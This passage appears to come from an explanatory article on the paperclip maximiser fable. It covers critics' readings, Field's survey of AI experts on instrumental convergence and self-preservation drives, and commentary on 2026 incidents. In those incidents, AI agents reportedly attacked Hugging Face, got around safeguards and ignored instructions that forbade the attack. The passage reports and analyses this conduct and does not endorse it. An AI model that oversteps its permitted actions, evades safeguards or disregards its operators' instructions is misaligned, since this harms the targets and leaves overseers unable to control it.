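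Nicholas Carr applied the story to the AI industry, asking whether people are already harvesting the world's resources in a monomaniacal attempt to optimise AI. Nielsen (2026), in *Is AI the Paperclip?*, quotes the main idea of Carr's essay of the same name, that Bostrom's tale is better as a fable about "people making AIs".

The paperclip maximiser is a fable and doesn't have to be probable, so objections from machine learning don't refute it. Read as economics, though, it implies that investment in AI will continue whatever customers do, which the American figures don't show so far. Some of the companies described as "maximisers" might keep building without customers for a while, since a founder with a controlling stake can spend shareholders' money on a personal ambition.

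The computer scientist Venkat Arun, in *Let's make paperclips!*, suspects that a world committed to making paperclips would be surprisingly rich. It would need a great deal of metal, electricity and research, and it would have to feed human workers for as long as it depended on them. After that, people might get nothing. In the growth model, the paperclip economy has no people in it and is exactly as rich as the human one.

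The Contrarian's *The Other AIs* raises a more practical concern about companies, calling superintelligent AI the ultimate "accountability sink", the writer Dan Davies's term for something that absorbs blame so that no person has to. It argues that discussing what a machine might decide to do one day draws attention away from what its makers are choosing to do now. That may be how companies benefit from the story, but it has no bearing on whether the story is true.

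### What AI experts know of the argument

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked AI experts how well they knew the ideas behind the example. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at the NeurIPS conference, and got 111 responses (about 10 per cent). About two thirds of respondents were academics, 16 per cent worked in industry and 9 per cent were AI safety researchers.

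Only 21 per cent said they knew "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, while 63 per cent had never heard of it or had only heard the name. The remaining 16 per cent or so knew a little. The abstract gives 21 per cent as the share who "had heard of" the term, which does not match the detailed results. The broader "AI alignment problem" was more familiar, with 47 per cent knowing it well or fairly well.

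Fifty-one per cent of respondents agreed that self-preservation and control drives would emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs. If the same people answered both this question and the one about the term "instrumental convergence", at least 14 per cent of them accepted something close to the idea without really knowing the term.

Field found that people who knew the term were less likely to think that others overstate catastrophic risks. He suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it. The correlation was weak, at −0.23, so familiarity accounted for only about 5 per cent of the variation in that opinion. The causation could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI risk. Judging by the averages Field reports for them, the survey included only about seven safety researchers, most of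 them from the fellowship programme that funded it.

He also ran a small experiment relevant to his explanation. Respondents read either a short case for taking AI risk seriously or an ordinary news article, then answered the questions about risk again. Opinions hardly changed in either group. If ignorance were the main cause of scepticism, reading a clear case for the risk should have made some difference, though people can learn only a little from a few minutes' reading.

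### The example after the 2026 incidents

Field did his survey before the attack on Hugging Face, which has since given commentators a real incident to compare with the story. Within about a week of OpenAI's admission, Patrick McGee's *Here Comes ‘Death by AI’* (2026) warned of an agent that kills a human who is in the way of its task and then carries on. The paperclip maximiser illustrates the same danger. The agents in July hurt nobody physically, so McGee's scenario is an extrapolation.

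Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) rejects "rogue" as an unhelpful anthropomorphism that suits headlines and hides the important issues. The article still treats the incidents as serious and reports researchers' calls for a slowdown. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* examines how far agents finding ways around safeguards supports the stronger claim that people will lose control of AI. The attack is good evidence that agents can get around safeguards, but much weaker evidence that people will lose control, because OpenAI could still switch the agents off.

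Investigators later found that OpenAI's instructions ruled out the attack and that many of the agents knew this. Alexander's use of the case therefore needs correcting, because in July he assumed that OpenAI had not told the agents to leave other companies alone, which would make the attack the result of a careless order. Better wording might have stopped some of the agents. But if training is the main reason so many ignored the instructions, the case is closer to Yudkowsky's reading than to the one Alexander used, although passing a test is a far less alien goal than making microscopic shapes.

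O'Connell, who listened to Bostrom's circle a decade ago, says that he never believed the story and found it more interesting as a sign of how rationalism can turn into a kind of madness. Erik J. Larson similarly argues in Engelsberg Ideas' *Will AI really turn us into paperclips?* (2026) that we learn less about AI from such thought experiments than about our own intuitions and fears. He also discusses older ones, including Newton's question whether the force that pulls an apple to the ground also holds the Moon in its orbit. Newton's question led to a calculation that astronomers could check against the Moon's actual path. Nobody has derived such a calculation from the paperclip maximiser, and the people who cite it most confidently, on either side, seldom say what they would expect to observe if they were wrong.
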